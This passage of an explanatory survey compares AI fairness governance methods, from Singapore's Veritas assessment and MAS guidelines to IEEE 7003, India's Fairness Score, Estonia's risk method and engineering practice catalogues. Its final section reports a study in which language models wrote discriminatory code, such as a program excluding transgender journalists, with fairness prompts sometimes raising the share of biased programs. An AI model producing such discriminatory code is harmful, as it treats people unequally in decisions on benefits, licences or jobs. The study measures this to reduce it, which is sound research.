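The published cases used synthetic or open data because a full assessment reveals a system's objectives, its performance and the profile of its customers. Banks consider this information sensitive, and privacy law may cover some of it. To keep the cases realistic, banks in the team assessed similar systems of their own internally. Other firms can therefore use the published cases to learn how to do an assessment, but the cases don't show that any real customer was treated better as a result.

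### Who decides what is fair

McCalman describes the bank's choice of criterion as "staking a claim". The owners of a system state what they think fairness requires of it and then supply evidence that it meets that standard. He defends this approach with an example from hiring. One employer uses quotas to counteract past discrimination, and another hides applicants' gender from its recruiters. Both have reasoned arguments that their method is fair, but the two methods lead to different hires. Requiring the same metric for every system would mean rejecting one of these methods regardless of the circumstances.

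The argument against a universal metric is convincing, but it does not show that a system's owners should decide how to judge its fairness. The invented bank's model without age passed because the bank had set a limit of ten percentage points and counted only reliable applicants. With a limit of 20 points, the original model would have passed too. If the bank had kept the ten-point limit but compared approval rates among all applicants, as Microsoft's Standard requires for systems that affect access to finance, even the version without age would have failed, because it approved 69.5% of younger applicants and 83% of older ones.

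McCalman responds that an expert assessor can judge whether the system does what its owners claim, but a wider group should judge whether the claim itself is fair. Firms can open the claim to criticism by sharing parts of the assessment with customers, ethics panels, regulators or the public. McCalman hoped that institutions would begin to publish their assessments, but the secrecy that kept real systems out of the case studies also gives banks a strong reason not to. If a bank doesn't publish, the only people who examine its claim are those who made it and an assessor whose main task is to check the evidence for it.

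### Which firms tried it

A large bank may have hundreds of models, and McCalman concedes that fully assessing each one could be "an impossible workload", though he doesn't estimate the hours or the cost. The method therefore lets a firm scale the work to the risk. A model that only informs research might be exempt, while one that makes consequential decisions about many people is assessed on all the questions. Banks already grade their models this way for financial risk, and the consortium designed the assessment to fit into those reviews, much as Microsoft's researchers attached their checklist to existing meetings.

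In February 2022 the consortium, which then had 27 members, released an open-source toolkit and five white papers. According to MAS's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies* (2022), the papers included an improved fairness method and a checklist for use during software development. The toolkit automates the calculation of fairness metrics and can connect to a firm's own IT systems, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*. It can speed up Part C considerably, but people still have to decide whom a loan might harm and whether a reason for using age is good enough.

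Version 2.0 followed in June 2023, when the consortium had 31 members. The Edge Singapore reported that BNY Mellon and Singapore's three big local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, had helped to test it. OCBC had been the only local bank outside the consortium in 2019, so its involvement in the testing is a small sign that interest had spread. The consortium also published a white paper on the experience of seven institutions, including HSBC, Standard Chartered and the insurer Singlife.

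Reports differ on how fully the seven firms adopted the method. The Edge Singapore wrote that they had "tried" it. RegTech Analyst's *Singapore’s MAS launches Veritas Toolkit 2.0 for responsible AI in FinTech* reports that they successfully integrated it into how they govern AI. That is a much stronger claim, because a bank can try a method on one model without changing how it handles the rest. Both reports draw on the consortium's own white paper.

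AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit* adapts the consortium's toolkit as a plug-in for AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework that is not limited to finance. Developers outside the consortium can also download it, but downloads are not evidence that anyone used it to change a system.

These pilots show that several large institutions can carry out the assessment, at least with help from the people who wrote it. The firms had chosen to join the project, and the accounts of the pilots come from its participants. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the method, no public comparison of how any of the firms treated customers before and after using it, and no test in which two assessors judged the same system separately. Such a test would be particularly informative because the assessment depends so much on what an assessor accepts as a justification.

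### From a voluntary method to supervision

In 2021, McCalman described the assessment as voluntary and hoped that regulators would learn from it. MAS moved towards firmer expectations in steps, first publishing a paper on good practices for managing AI model risks, such as independent validation of a model before use if the stakes are high enough. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* notes that MAS encouraged firms to consult these practices and was considering supervisory guidance for 2025.

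That guidance came out as a draft on 13 November 2025. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary, says it complements the FEAT principles and covers oversight, risk-management systems, controls over the AI life cycle, and staff capability. The draft kept the central idea of the Veritas method by leaving each firm to define a "fair" outcome and set controls accordingly. The industry had little reason to object, and ASIFMA (2026), an association of Asian securities firms, replied that it strongly supported the regulator's aim of promoting responsible AI.

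MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, and MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee the risks with clear accountability (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Firms may tailor their approach to their risks (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*). A bank can presumably meet the fairness expectations with either the Veritas assessment or its own method.

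The guidelines also make firms responsible for managing the risks of AI that they obtain from others. These firms may find the Veritas questions hard to answer. Li's slides distinguish the developer of a system from the firm that deploys it, and a bank that buys a credit model needs the developer's help to answer Part B. Teams that build on another company's model have similar trouble with the dataset items in Microsoft's checklist.

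The new rules take effect in two stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the date for oversight and risk-management systems, and 7 October 2028 for life-cycle controls and capability. The draft placed fairness among the life-cycle controls. If the final text keeps it there, MAS will expect firms to have fairness controls by the 2028 date, almost ten years after it told them their AI should be fair.

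Meanwhile the industry, like Microsoft, has widened its attention to AI risks in general. In March 2026 a consortium of 24 firms working with MAS on a project called MindForge published a toolkit for managing these risks. The toolkit covers generative AI and AI agents as well as older predictive models, according to MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 about what further guidance on agents would be useful.

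## The IEEE 7003 standard and India's fairness rating standard

Singapore's regulator lets each bank define fairness for itself, so two banks can pass a Veritas assessment by meeting quite different criteria. A customer who wants to compare them needs a common standard. The engineers' association IEEE standardised the work a team does on bias and the record it keeps. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of the government's telecoms department, standardised tests that produce a single score.

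### IEEE 7003: a process and a Bias Profile

IEEE published its standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024, in January 2025 after seven years of work, according to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*. The standard is free to download.

IEEE 7003 centres on the Bias Profile, a record of a system's bias considerations that the team builds up alongside the usual stages of development. IEEE's working group gives the profile two purposes, to make the best use of "productive bias" and to reduce harmful bias. Any tool that selects people has to favour some over others, and the CV-sorting tool in the Microsoft example should favour applicants who speak the customers' language. Its penalty for career breaks was a harmful bias because it fell mostly on women.

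In its description of the standard, IEEE (2025) lists three elements, which the same tool can illustrate:

- Criteria for choosing validation data, the examples that a team uses to check a model. The CV team would have to notice that its data included only 40 qualified women aged 50 and over.
- Guidelines for setting and communicating the boundaries within which the algorithm has been designed and validated. The team would tell clients that it had checked the tool on applicants for call-centre jobs, so that nobody used it to rank existing staff for redundancy.
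- Suggestions for managing users' expectations, so that people don't misread the output, for instance by taking a correlation for a cause. Recruiters would learn that a low score does not mean that anything on the CV makes someone a worse employee.

The team and its managers decide which biases are productive and how large a gap they will accept. IEEE covers measurement in a separate standard, IEEE 3198-2025, which defines fairness metrics and describes how to calculate them and set up tests (IEEE, 2025).

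The international bodies ISO and IEC divided the subject in a similar way. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) is a technical report on sources of bias and ways to measure it. A later specification, TS 12791 (ISO/IEC, 2024), covers the treatment of unwanted bias in models that sort cases or predict numbers. In its first stage, before design begins, a team identifies the people affected, addresses procurement and data sources, and then sets acceptance criteria, so it has to commit to those criteria before it knows how its model performs.

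### India's standard: from a questionnaire to a score

TEC's interest in fairness began with telecoms, where a biased system could, for example, give people in some regions or with some types of phone worse network access. TEC's 2023 standard also covers other industries, and governments, businesses and non-profits can all use it, according to OpenGov Asia.

*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes three steps. Two of the three authors work at TEC.

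1. The organisation fills in a questionnaire about possible sources of bias in the data, the model and the setting. The answers place the system at high, medium or low risk.
2. It chooses fairness metrics and thresholds to suit the system's use.
3. It tests the system, including in scenarios that imitate real use, and combines the results into a Bias Index for each characteristic, such as sex, and a Fairness Score for the whole system.

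The risk level helps determine what test data the organisation needs and how much bias it may tolerate, so a high-risk system should get harder tests and tighter limits. The risk level is not used to calculate the score. The standard also includes a template for reporting the results.

The formula comes from *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022), which also proposes a 12-step procedure for issuing certificates. An assessor picks the characteristics to check and names a privileged and an unprivileged group for each. The assessor then sets a tolerance band (0.1 either side of the ideal value in the paper) and calculates a set of metrics. The paper uses two metrics that describe the training records and three that describe the model's decisions on test cases.

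Suppose the invented bank from the Singapore example assesses its model without age, treating people under 30 as the unprivileged group. To keep the example short, its 1,000 applicants serve as both training records and test cases.

| Metric | Under 30 | 30 and over | Value | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference (share who repay) | 80% | 90% | −0.10 | 0.100 |
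| Disparate impact (the same shares as a ratio) | 80% | 90% | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| Equal opportunity difference (reliable applicants approved) | 80% | 88.9% | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Equal mis-opportunity difference (defaulters approved) | 27.5% | 30% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Average odds difference (mean of the last two, sign reversed) | | | −0.057 | 0.057 |

The ideal value is 1 for the ratio and 0 for the differences. The assessor squares the five distances from these ideals, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives a Bias Index of 0.083. If the assessment covered several characteristics, the assessor would combine their indexes in the same way. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the Fairness Score, which is 0.917 here. Agarwal and colleagues count a score of 0.9 or more as fair, so this model passes. The version that uses age scores 0.862 and fails.

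However, the passing model's disparate impact is outside the tolerance band. The procedure has no rule for a model that passes on the score but fails on one of the metrics, so the certifier still has to use judgement when deciding "based on the above observations".

### How much the score depends on its ingredients

Agarwal and colleagues tried the procedure on seven versions of three public datasets and concluded that it judged the models correctly. Two of their results are less reassuring. In the first, a model predicted which health-insurance customers would also like vehicle insurance. Its decisions were almost equally accurate for men and women, but it scored 0.888, just below the pass mark. Nearly all of the shortfall came from disparate impact in the training records. The published values imply that about 13.8% of the men and 10.4% of the women were interested. The difference of 3.4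 percentage points is well inside the band, but the ratio of 0.75 is well outside it.

The second is a credit model trained on German records that the researchers had rebalanced by sex. It scored 0.914 and passed, even though its rate of wrongly approving bad risks was 16.7 percentage points higher for men than for women. The original dataset has only 1,000 records, so some of that gap may be due to chance. The score was high mainly because the rebalanced records had perfect values on two of the five metrics.

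Developers may refuse to share their training data. In that case the procedure allows the certifier to leave out the two metrics that describe it, provided the certificate mentions this. Recalculating the scores from the other three reverses both verdicts:

| | All five metrics | Three metrics on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 0.888 (fail) | 0.991 (pass) |
| German credit, rebalanced | 0.914 (pass) | 0.888 (fail) |

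A firm that knows this could choose whether to share its data according to which score is better.

Averaging causes a similar problem across characteristics. A Bias Index above 0.1 counts as biased, but a system with an index of 0.17 for race and zero for both sex and marital status gets a Fairness Score of 0.902 and passes. If race were the only characteristic assessed, the system would score 0.83 and fail. Agarwal and colleagues concede that someone could manipulate the choice of groups to get a favourable result, and they leave open who should choose the characteristics.

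*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, January 2026) presents software that takes a user through the three steps and produces a report ready for certification. The user first rates the risk in seven areas, including data, deployment and human oversight, on a five-point scale. The software then calculates the metrics with margins of error. The government paid for the work because a tool competing with free ones from IBM and Microsoft was unlikely to make money.

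Nishpaksh changes the formula in two ways. First, it calculates the first two metrics from the model's decisions instead of the training records. On that basis, the invented bank's model scores 0.894 instead of 0.917 and fails. Second, and more seriously, it measures how far a model is from a "fair" baseline model, whereas the 2022 formula measures how far it is from perfect equality. When Prakash and colleagues tested the tool on the COMPAS data about reoffending, this baseline had larger gaps between groups than the model they had built to be racially biased, on every metric they published. The difference in selection rates, for example, was 0.187 for the baseline and 0.106 for the biased model. With this baseline, a model with no gaps would score about 0.6, while a copy of the baseline would score 1. Prakash and colleagues nevertheless describe the baseline as the closest to ideal and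 the test as a success. Until someone corrects this, the tool could give a less fair model the higher score.

### A comparable score or a process that fits the case

A rating would help buyers such as hospitals and small firms, which usually can't test an AI product for bias and have little reason to trust the seller's word. Agarwal and colleagues compare the certificate they want with website security audits, in which a neutral agency checks every site against the same benchmark. A Bias Profile is much less useful to these buyers, because to compare two products they would have to read two long documents and judge whose reasoning was better.

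A shared benchmark requires a shared definition of fairness, though, and Chouldechova and Kleinberg's results show why no definition suits every case. Suppose a model in the earlier tax example, where the base rates are 50% and 20%, caught every faulty return and never flagged a correct one. It would have no gap on any of the three metrics that describe decisions, but its Fairness Score would be only 0.79 because the groups' records differ. A low score can be a useful warning that the records may be biased, but it doesn't show whether they are biased or the groups really differ, and a buyer who sees only "0.79" will probably blame the model.

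Agarwal and colleagues write that the tolerance band should ideally stay fixed "for proper benchmarking", but also that its width can depend on the use. They allow different metrics for different systems, yet maintain that the scores remain comparable. These positions are hard to reconcile. If one lender's 0.93 is based on approval rates and another's on error rates, the two scores measure different things even though they look comparable.

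A process standard avoids this problem because each team can choose the measure that fits its case. A team screening for breast cancer, for example, can record why its model should flag women more often than men. The weakness is that a team can keep a complete and honest record of an unfair system. The invented bank could have satisfied an auditor with a thorough Bias Profile for its original model, even though the model turned away reliable young applicants.

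The two approaches can be combined. Most of the problems with India's score come from reducing several measurements to one number. A certificate that listed each metric separately for each group, always calculated in the same way, would be almost as easy to compare and much harder to misread. The seller could then use a Bias Profile to explain which metric matters most for the product and why.

### Estonia's method

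Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs commissioned a method that also ends in a decision but does not require a fairness metric. *Algorithmic bias risk management* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025) sets out four stages, which a working group records in a spreadsheet. The current English version dates from 21 October 2025.

The group first fills in a "passport" that records the system's goals, its owner and the people it affects. It then describes each way the system uses AI, including whether a person really considers the output or simply confirms it. In the third stage, the group lists threats, ideally 10 to 30, each in the form "this event causes this kind of harm". Every member scores the likelihood and impact of each threat, preferably in private so that the first score doesn't sway the others. Finally, the group looks for remedies for the serious threats and scores those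 threats again as if the remedies were in place.

Suppose an employment office wants a model to pick job-seekers for training courses. One threat is that the model underestimates how long older people will stay out of work, so they miss out on training. Five group members rate the likelihood of this threat at 4, 3, 4, 5 and 4 out of 5, an average of 4. They propose that a caseworker review every refusal, and lower the likelihood to 2 on the assumption that this review is in place. The group takes its assessment to someone with the authority to accept risks on the organisation's behalf. That person decides whether to deploy the system as it is, deploy it with changes or withdraw it, and signs the decision.

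This settles who can say "no-go", a question that troubled users of Microsoft's checklist. The best time for the threat analysis is after a design or prototype exists but before full development begins. For a purchased product, it is before the organisation has invested heavily in it.

The method's numbers are opinions, however. In the example, nobody has measured how the model treats older people or whether caseworkers overturn its mistakes. Bogdanov and colleagues recommend testing for bias where that seems feasible, but a group can finish the spreadsheet without doing so. They tried the method before publication and added answers to questions that arose, such as how many scenarios to describe. That probably made the method easier to use, but it isn't evidence that the scores predict harm.

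### Who uses the two standards

Neither standard has much of a public record of use. The software company Modulos does report, in *Contributing to IEEE on Algorithmic Bias* (2026), that it helped to shape IEEE 7003 and has built it into the product it sells for managing AI. IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, but it covers AI ethics more broadly, so its certificates would not show how many teams follow 7003.

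India planned from the start to make its assessment voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that certification was still at an early stage in September 2025. There were proposals for leading universities to set up laboratories to assess systems, on the grounds that universities have fewer commercial conflicts of interest than private auditors. Agarwal and Nene add that developers who test their own systems for fairness generally don't issue certificates based on those tests. Avinash Agarwal, a government official, is also an author of the formula, the proposals to extend the standard and the paper on Nishpaksh, so most of the published evidence comes from people with a stake in the standard.

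There appears to be no public case of a government requiring either standard when it buys AI. New York City requires bias audits for some hiring tools, but under its own rules.

The Indian standard's scope may also limit its use. It covers data in tables and models trained on labelled examples, which suits credit scoring but not chatbots or image generators. In 2025 TEC's staff proposed adding tests for images, text and large language models, such as swapping "he" and "she" in a passage and checking whether the model does equally well on both versions.

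### Guidance in the United States and Europe

The main federal guidance in the United States, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. It covers AI risks in general and is less detailed than TEC's standard. In the accompanying playbook, NIST advises organisations to reassess regularly whether their metrics are still appropriate, using reports of errors and of effects on the communities concerned. A score calculated only at launch would not satisfy that advice, and Agarwal and colleagues likewise recommend periodic recertification.

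European standards will carry more legal weight. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to deal with possible bias but does not specify a metric or a limit. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that firms following such a standard benefit from a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has accepted it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that these firms meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

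The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still being developed. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives 21 August 2024 as the start of the work and shows only a planned document number. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the draft's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final text keeps that wording, which biases count as unwanted will depend largely on what firms write in their own specifications, as it does under IEEE 7003 and in Singapore. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European process, questions whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights. Leaving the choice to firms does not answer that objection, because firms have no more legitimacy to decide such matters than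 standards bodies do.

Related standards are further along. The draft risk management standard went out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A vote on the quality management standard closed on 11 June 2026, but its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists it as not harmonised.

CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write these standards, decided to speed up the process by letting a draft skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. They will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they use this route for the bias standard, they may not address objections to how it defines unwanted bias until after firms have begun to follow it.

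## Practices for each stage of machine-learning development

A standard such as IEEE 7003 requires a team to consider and record its decisions about bias, but leaves the engineering to the team. Software-engineering researchers have instead taken a development process that data scientists already follow and added fairness tasks to each stage, including specific ways to treat the data or train the model.

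### Fair CRISP-DM, phase by phase

CRISP-DM (cross-industry standard process for data mining) dates from the late 1990s and divides a data project into six phases. Companies and universities use it widely for machine learning, but it contains nothing about fairness. In *Fair CRISP-DM*, Singh, Singh and Joshi (2022) collected the biases described in earlier research and assigned them to the phases where a team should deal with them.

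Most of the planning falls in the first phase, business understanding, for which Singh and colleagues list 14 steps. The team identifies the people with an interest in the system, including civil-society groups, and works out with them what fairness means for this use. It decides how to weigh fairness against accuracy, privacy and other aims, and which variables to leave out. It also plans audits, human supervision of the model's decisions and a formal way to appeal them. In this phase, the hypothetical bank from the Singapore example would have to decide whether to compare approval rates among all applicants or only among those who would repay. The 14 steps don't include considering whether to build the system at all, which is part of Microsoft's checklist from the start.

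In the data understanding phase, the team examines how its data was collected. A city that collects data on potholes from smartphones will miss neighbourhoods where few people own one. The team also checks its label and looks for proxies. Medical models sometimes use race in place of a patient's living conditions, and measuring those conditions directly might give better predictions. Another danger is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole dataset disappears or reverses within each group. Large loans might look safer overall because older customers take out more of them and repay more reliably, even though large loans are riskier than small ones at every age. Singh and colleagues suggest preparing the data for each group separately in such cases.

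During data preparation, the team corrects the sample by adding records from under-represented groups and sampling at random. Random sampling offers limited protection because a random sample contains few members of a small group. The team with the CV tool had only 40 qualified older women in its test data, a number that random sampling could easily have produced.

Modelling is the most mathematical phase. Training normally minimises prediction error, and the model with the lowest error may well have a large gap between groups. A team can set a limit on how closely the model's decisions may follow a characteristic such as sex, and let the algorithm find the most accurate model within that limit. Alternatively, it can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

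total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

Suppose the bank has two candidate models. One has an error of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20, and the other has an error of 0.12 and a gap of 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.120 and 0.125, so the more accurate model has the lower total. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.200 and 0.145, so the fairer model does. The two are equal when λ is about 0.13. No formula supplies the right value of λ. It expresses how much accuracy the bank will give up for a smaller gap, so whoever sets it is making a decision that was supposed to be settled with the people affected in the first phase.

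For the evaluation phase, Singh and colleagues warn against unsuitable criteria and mention two free toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, but they don't explain how to choose a metric or a limit. A journal version, *Integrating Fairness in Machine Learning Development Life Cycle* (2022), includes recommendations on making fairness part of evaluation.

At deployment, the team watches for changes in the population and retrains the model when they occur. Most of the other concerns in this phase apply to recommendation systems. For example, users can only click on what the system shows them, so a model retrained on those clicks learns to show more of the same.

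Singh and colleagues call their list a checklist from which teams should pick whatever is relevant. They built it from published research and did not try it with a team, so it is unclear whether two teams would pick the same items.

### A catalogue of 28 practices

Fair CRISP-DM is organised around biases, whereas *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering* (Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, 2025) starts from remedies. The researchers collected 135 studies by searching the research database Scopus and following up references and citations. From these they extracted 414 possible practices, which they merged into 28 and sorted into six stages of development. They also suggest how to apply each practice to COMPAS, the American reoffending score.

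| Stage | Practices | Studies | A suggestion for COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 3 | 16 | Ask legal experts which fairness constraints the system needs |
| Data preparation | 7 | 55 | Draw a causal graph to see whether results depend on sensitive characteristics |
| Model building | 4 | 44 | Penalise the model for relying on skin colour |
| Training and testing | 6 | 38 | Generate test cases to find out which ethnic groups get harsher predictions |
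| Verification and validation | 5 | 51 | Set a minimum level of fairness for every group |
| Maintenance and evolution | 3 | 6 | Monitor predictions, correct unfair ones and retrain |

One simple practice, oversampling, copies randomly chosen records from a smaller group until it is as large as the other. With 400 younger and 600 older applicants, the bank would copy 200 of the younger applicants' records. Undersampling would instead discard 200 of the older applicants' records. Copying makes errors on younger applicants count for more in training, but it adds no new information, and it also copies any wrong labels.

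Adversarial learning is a more elaborate method that trains two models. The first predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and the second predicts the defendant's ethnicity from that prediction. Training rewards the first model for accuracy and penalises it when the second predicts ethnicity well, so the first model learns to make predictions that reveal little about ethnicity. This reduces accuracy somewhat when recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, as they do in the COMPAS data, because even perfect predictions would then reveal something about ethnicity.

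Researchers use mutation testing to check a model for fairness without changing the model. The tester makes a small change to a record, such as swapping the person's sex, and runs the model again. If the prediction changes, the model depends on sex. If it doesn't, the model may still depend on a proxy for sex that the tester left unchanged.

The catalogue is a useful map of what researchers have proposed, but a practice did not have to work to be included. Voria and colleagues classified 77 of the 135 studies as proposing a solution and only 15 as evaluating existing ones. The suggestions for COMPAS also call for caution. One is to oversample Black defendants, who already make up about half of the records that ProPublica published, more than any other group. The problem with those records is more likely to be the label, since an arrest is an imperfect proxy for a crime. The order of the stages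 is also questionable, because setting a minimum level of fairness comes fifth, after the team has built and tested its model.

### An experiment with eight techniques

Three of the catalogue's researchers then joined three colleagues to test some of it. Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, chose practices that machine-learning experts had rated in a survey for their effect on fairness, how often people use them and how much effort they take. They turned these into eight techniques:

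- oversampling and undersampling
- label encoding, which replaces categories such as "married" with numbers
- simple and iterative imputation, two ways of filling gaps in records with estimates
- feature selection, which keeps only the most informative variables
- regularisation, which restrains a model from fitting its training data too closely
- mutation testing

The researchers used five public datasets, each representing one field, and trained only random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For each dataset, they trained one model without any of the techniques and one with each technique, for a total of 45 models. They measured performance in four ways, including accuracy, and fairness in three: average odds difference (which compares error rates), the difference in false discovery rates, and disparate impact (the ratio of selection rates).

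| Dataset and prediction | Groups compared by | Fairness metrics that changed significantly | Techniques not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit: credit risk | Sex | All three | Mutation testing |
| Bank Marketing: whether a client will take a deposit account | Age | False discovery rate difference, disparate impact | Mutation testing, undersampling, regularisation |
| COMPAS: reoffending | Sex | Average odds difference | None |
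| Communities and Crime: violent crime | Race | Average odds difference | Mutation testing |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Sex | None | Regularisation, feature selection |

Parziale and colleagues conclude that the techniques work best in finance and worst in the "economic" field, which the Adult data represent. They also conclude that techniques for preparing data generally improve fairness with little loss of performance, while mutation testing reduces performance a lot and improves fairness only a little.

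The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The paper leaves the sizes of the fairness gains and accuracy losses to an online appendix. It reports the statistical significance of the changes and the ratio of performance lost to fairness gained, averaged over all the pairs of metrics. It recommends a combination of technique and dataset if this ratio is between −1 and 1, as it was for 30 of the 40 combinations. The calculation failed for three others, for instance because it involved dividing by zero.

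A ratio of this kind cannot separate good results from bad ones. It is 0.5 whether accuracy falls by one point and fairness improves by two, or accuracy rises by one point and fairness worsens by two. A technique that made a model much less fair without affecting its accuracy would score zero, which would look like an excellent result. Parziale and colleagues recommend six of the eight techniques for the Adult data, even though they found no significant improvement there on any metric.

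The significance tests have a different weakness. They apparently compare all eight techniques together with a single untreated model, so a significant result doesn't show which technique worked. The lowest p-value in the results, 0.0078, is the smallest that eight comparisons can produce (2 in 256), and it means that all eight models differed from the untreated one in the same direction. That could be because every technique helped, or because the untreated model was unusually unfair by chance, since training a random forest involves random choices. Repeating the training many times would have separated these explanations.

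The German Credit results, the best of the five, give some reason to suspect the second. Simple imputation, iterative imputation and label encoding all have the same ratio on that dataset, −0.0158. Its standard version has no missing values, so imputation had nothing to fill in. If those models were fairer than the untreated one, something other than imputation was probably responsible.

Mutation testing was an odd candidate for removing unfairness, because a test only detects it. The paper does not explain how the researchers used mutation testing to change the model.

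The broader conclusion that no technique works everywhere is still plausible. Parziale and colleagues cite an earlier large comparison of bias-reduction techniques whose results also varied with the task, model, characteristic and metric. But one dataset per field can't show that finance as a whole responds better to these techniques than criminal justice does.

Even a flawless version of this experiment would test techniques rather than a process, because the researchers chose the dataset, groups, metrics and technique themselves. A team that follows Fair CRISP-DM or the catalogue has to make those choices under a deadline, and may choose badly or skip the step.

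### Where research and practice concentrate

The catalogue has only three practices for the requirements stage, and the wider literature has the same gap. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, narrowed 1,722 search results down to 95 studies and sorted them by the stages of machine learning they address. Some studies count towards several stages:

| Stage | Studies out of 95 |
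|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 6 |
| Collecting and preparing data | 25 |
| Developing the model | 31 |
| Evaluating the model | 28 |
| Monitoring and retraining | 34 |

The last figure is misleadingly encouraging. Nepomuceno and Petrillo also sorted the studies by the stages of ordinary software development, where 30 of the 34 appear under testing and only 11 under deployment or maintenance. Most of them seem to be about testing a finished model rather than monitoring one in use.

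Of the 95 studies, 82 came entirely from universities or research centres. Nepomuceno and Petrillo rated only 11 of the solutions as fully developed or proven in real operation. Many of the studies use the same datasets. Adult appears in 48, German Credit in 37, COMPAS in 30 and Bank Marketing in 27, and Parziale and colleagues used all four. The studies mention reweighting more often than any other technique, and Amsterdam later used it in a real welfare system.

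This concentration is understandable, because a researcher can download a dataset, apply a technique and publish the change in a metric, while studying how a bank decides what to predict requires access to the bank. But many causes of unfairness arise before a dataset exists.

Writing from outside academic journals has a similar slant. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, analysed 65 reports, guidelines and blog posts. On how to manage fairness, they found 55 passages about training models and reducing bias, 31 about monitoring and evaluation, 30 about data, and 14 about requirements and policy. Yet the sources attributed unfairness to data 112 times and to model design 48 times. Part of this mismatch arises because Nguyen and colleagues count resampling the data as a training technique. The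 figures also measure what organisations write about, which may differ from what their engineers do.

The same three researchers therefore interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025). Their invitations did not mention fairness, so the sample is less likely than Microsoft's to consist of people who already cared about it.

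Many interviewees at first confused fairness with accuracy. One said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". The interviewers explained the term to people who did not know it, so some later answers probably show more understanding of fairness than those people apply in their daily work. Twelve of the 26 interviewees defined fairness in terms of the quality and balance of the data, and ten in terms of the model's behaviour.

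A few interviewees worked in ways consistent with the frameworks. One data science manager had added fairness to the templates for planning each round of work and had results broken down by gender, age and region. Another interviewee met the finance department to agree which characteristics a model should ignore. A third asked a chatbot the same question on behalf of Christians and Muslims and compared the answers. More often, interviewees handled fairness informally. Boufaied and colleagues report that none of the last 14 people they interviewed relied on a formal technique or protocol to promote it. Teams frequently put deadlines, missing features and the model's performance ahead of fairness.

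Vague requirements make this easier. Boufaied and colleagues quote a requirement from earlier research that a loan system must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer can't test that, and a lender has to consider an applicant's finances. The invented bank's limit of ten percentage points is testable, although it is open to criticism.

### Fairness instructions for AI that writes code

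AI now writes much of the code that people used to write, so a fairness requirement may have to work as an instruction to a model. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested this with 343 programming tasks, such as writing a function that decides who qualifies for a benefit, a licence or a job. They ran each program on invented people who were identical except for one characteristic, such as religion, and counted the program as biased if its answer changed. One program for picking suitable journalists excluded transgender people.

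The researchers tested four language models, which wrote biased programs in 28% to 61% of cases. They then added a request to think step by step and "consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness". The share of biased programs rose from 61% to 73% with GPT-3.5 and from 40% to 56% with Google's codechat-bison. It barely changed with Claude 3 Haiku and fell slightly with CodeLlama. Also telling Claude 3 Haiku that it was "a fair and impartial code developer" raised its share from 36% to 49%. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to current coding agents.

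The findings on how the instruction was worded and which role received it may stay relevant for longer. Rabbi and colleagues set up copies of GPT-3.5 as a small software team, with a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester. This setup reduced bias when the early roles correctly defined what the program should and should not take into account. Adding a fairness instruction to every role led to worse results than giving no such instruction. The researchers suggest that when every agent is responsible for fairness, it might be that none of them deals with it.

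Dividing the work among separate agents gave the best results. Before the developer agent writes any code, another agent reads the task and sorts the available facts about a person into those the decision requires and those it must not use. Any fact the task doesn't clearly call for is forbidden. A reviewer then checks the program for forbidden facts and another agent rewrites the code, for up to three rounds. Compared with a developer agent alone, this cut bias by 65% and raised the share of correct decisions about which facts to use from 76% to 84%.

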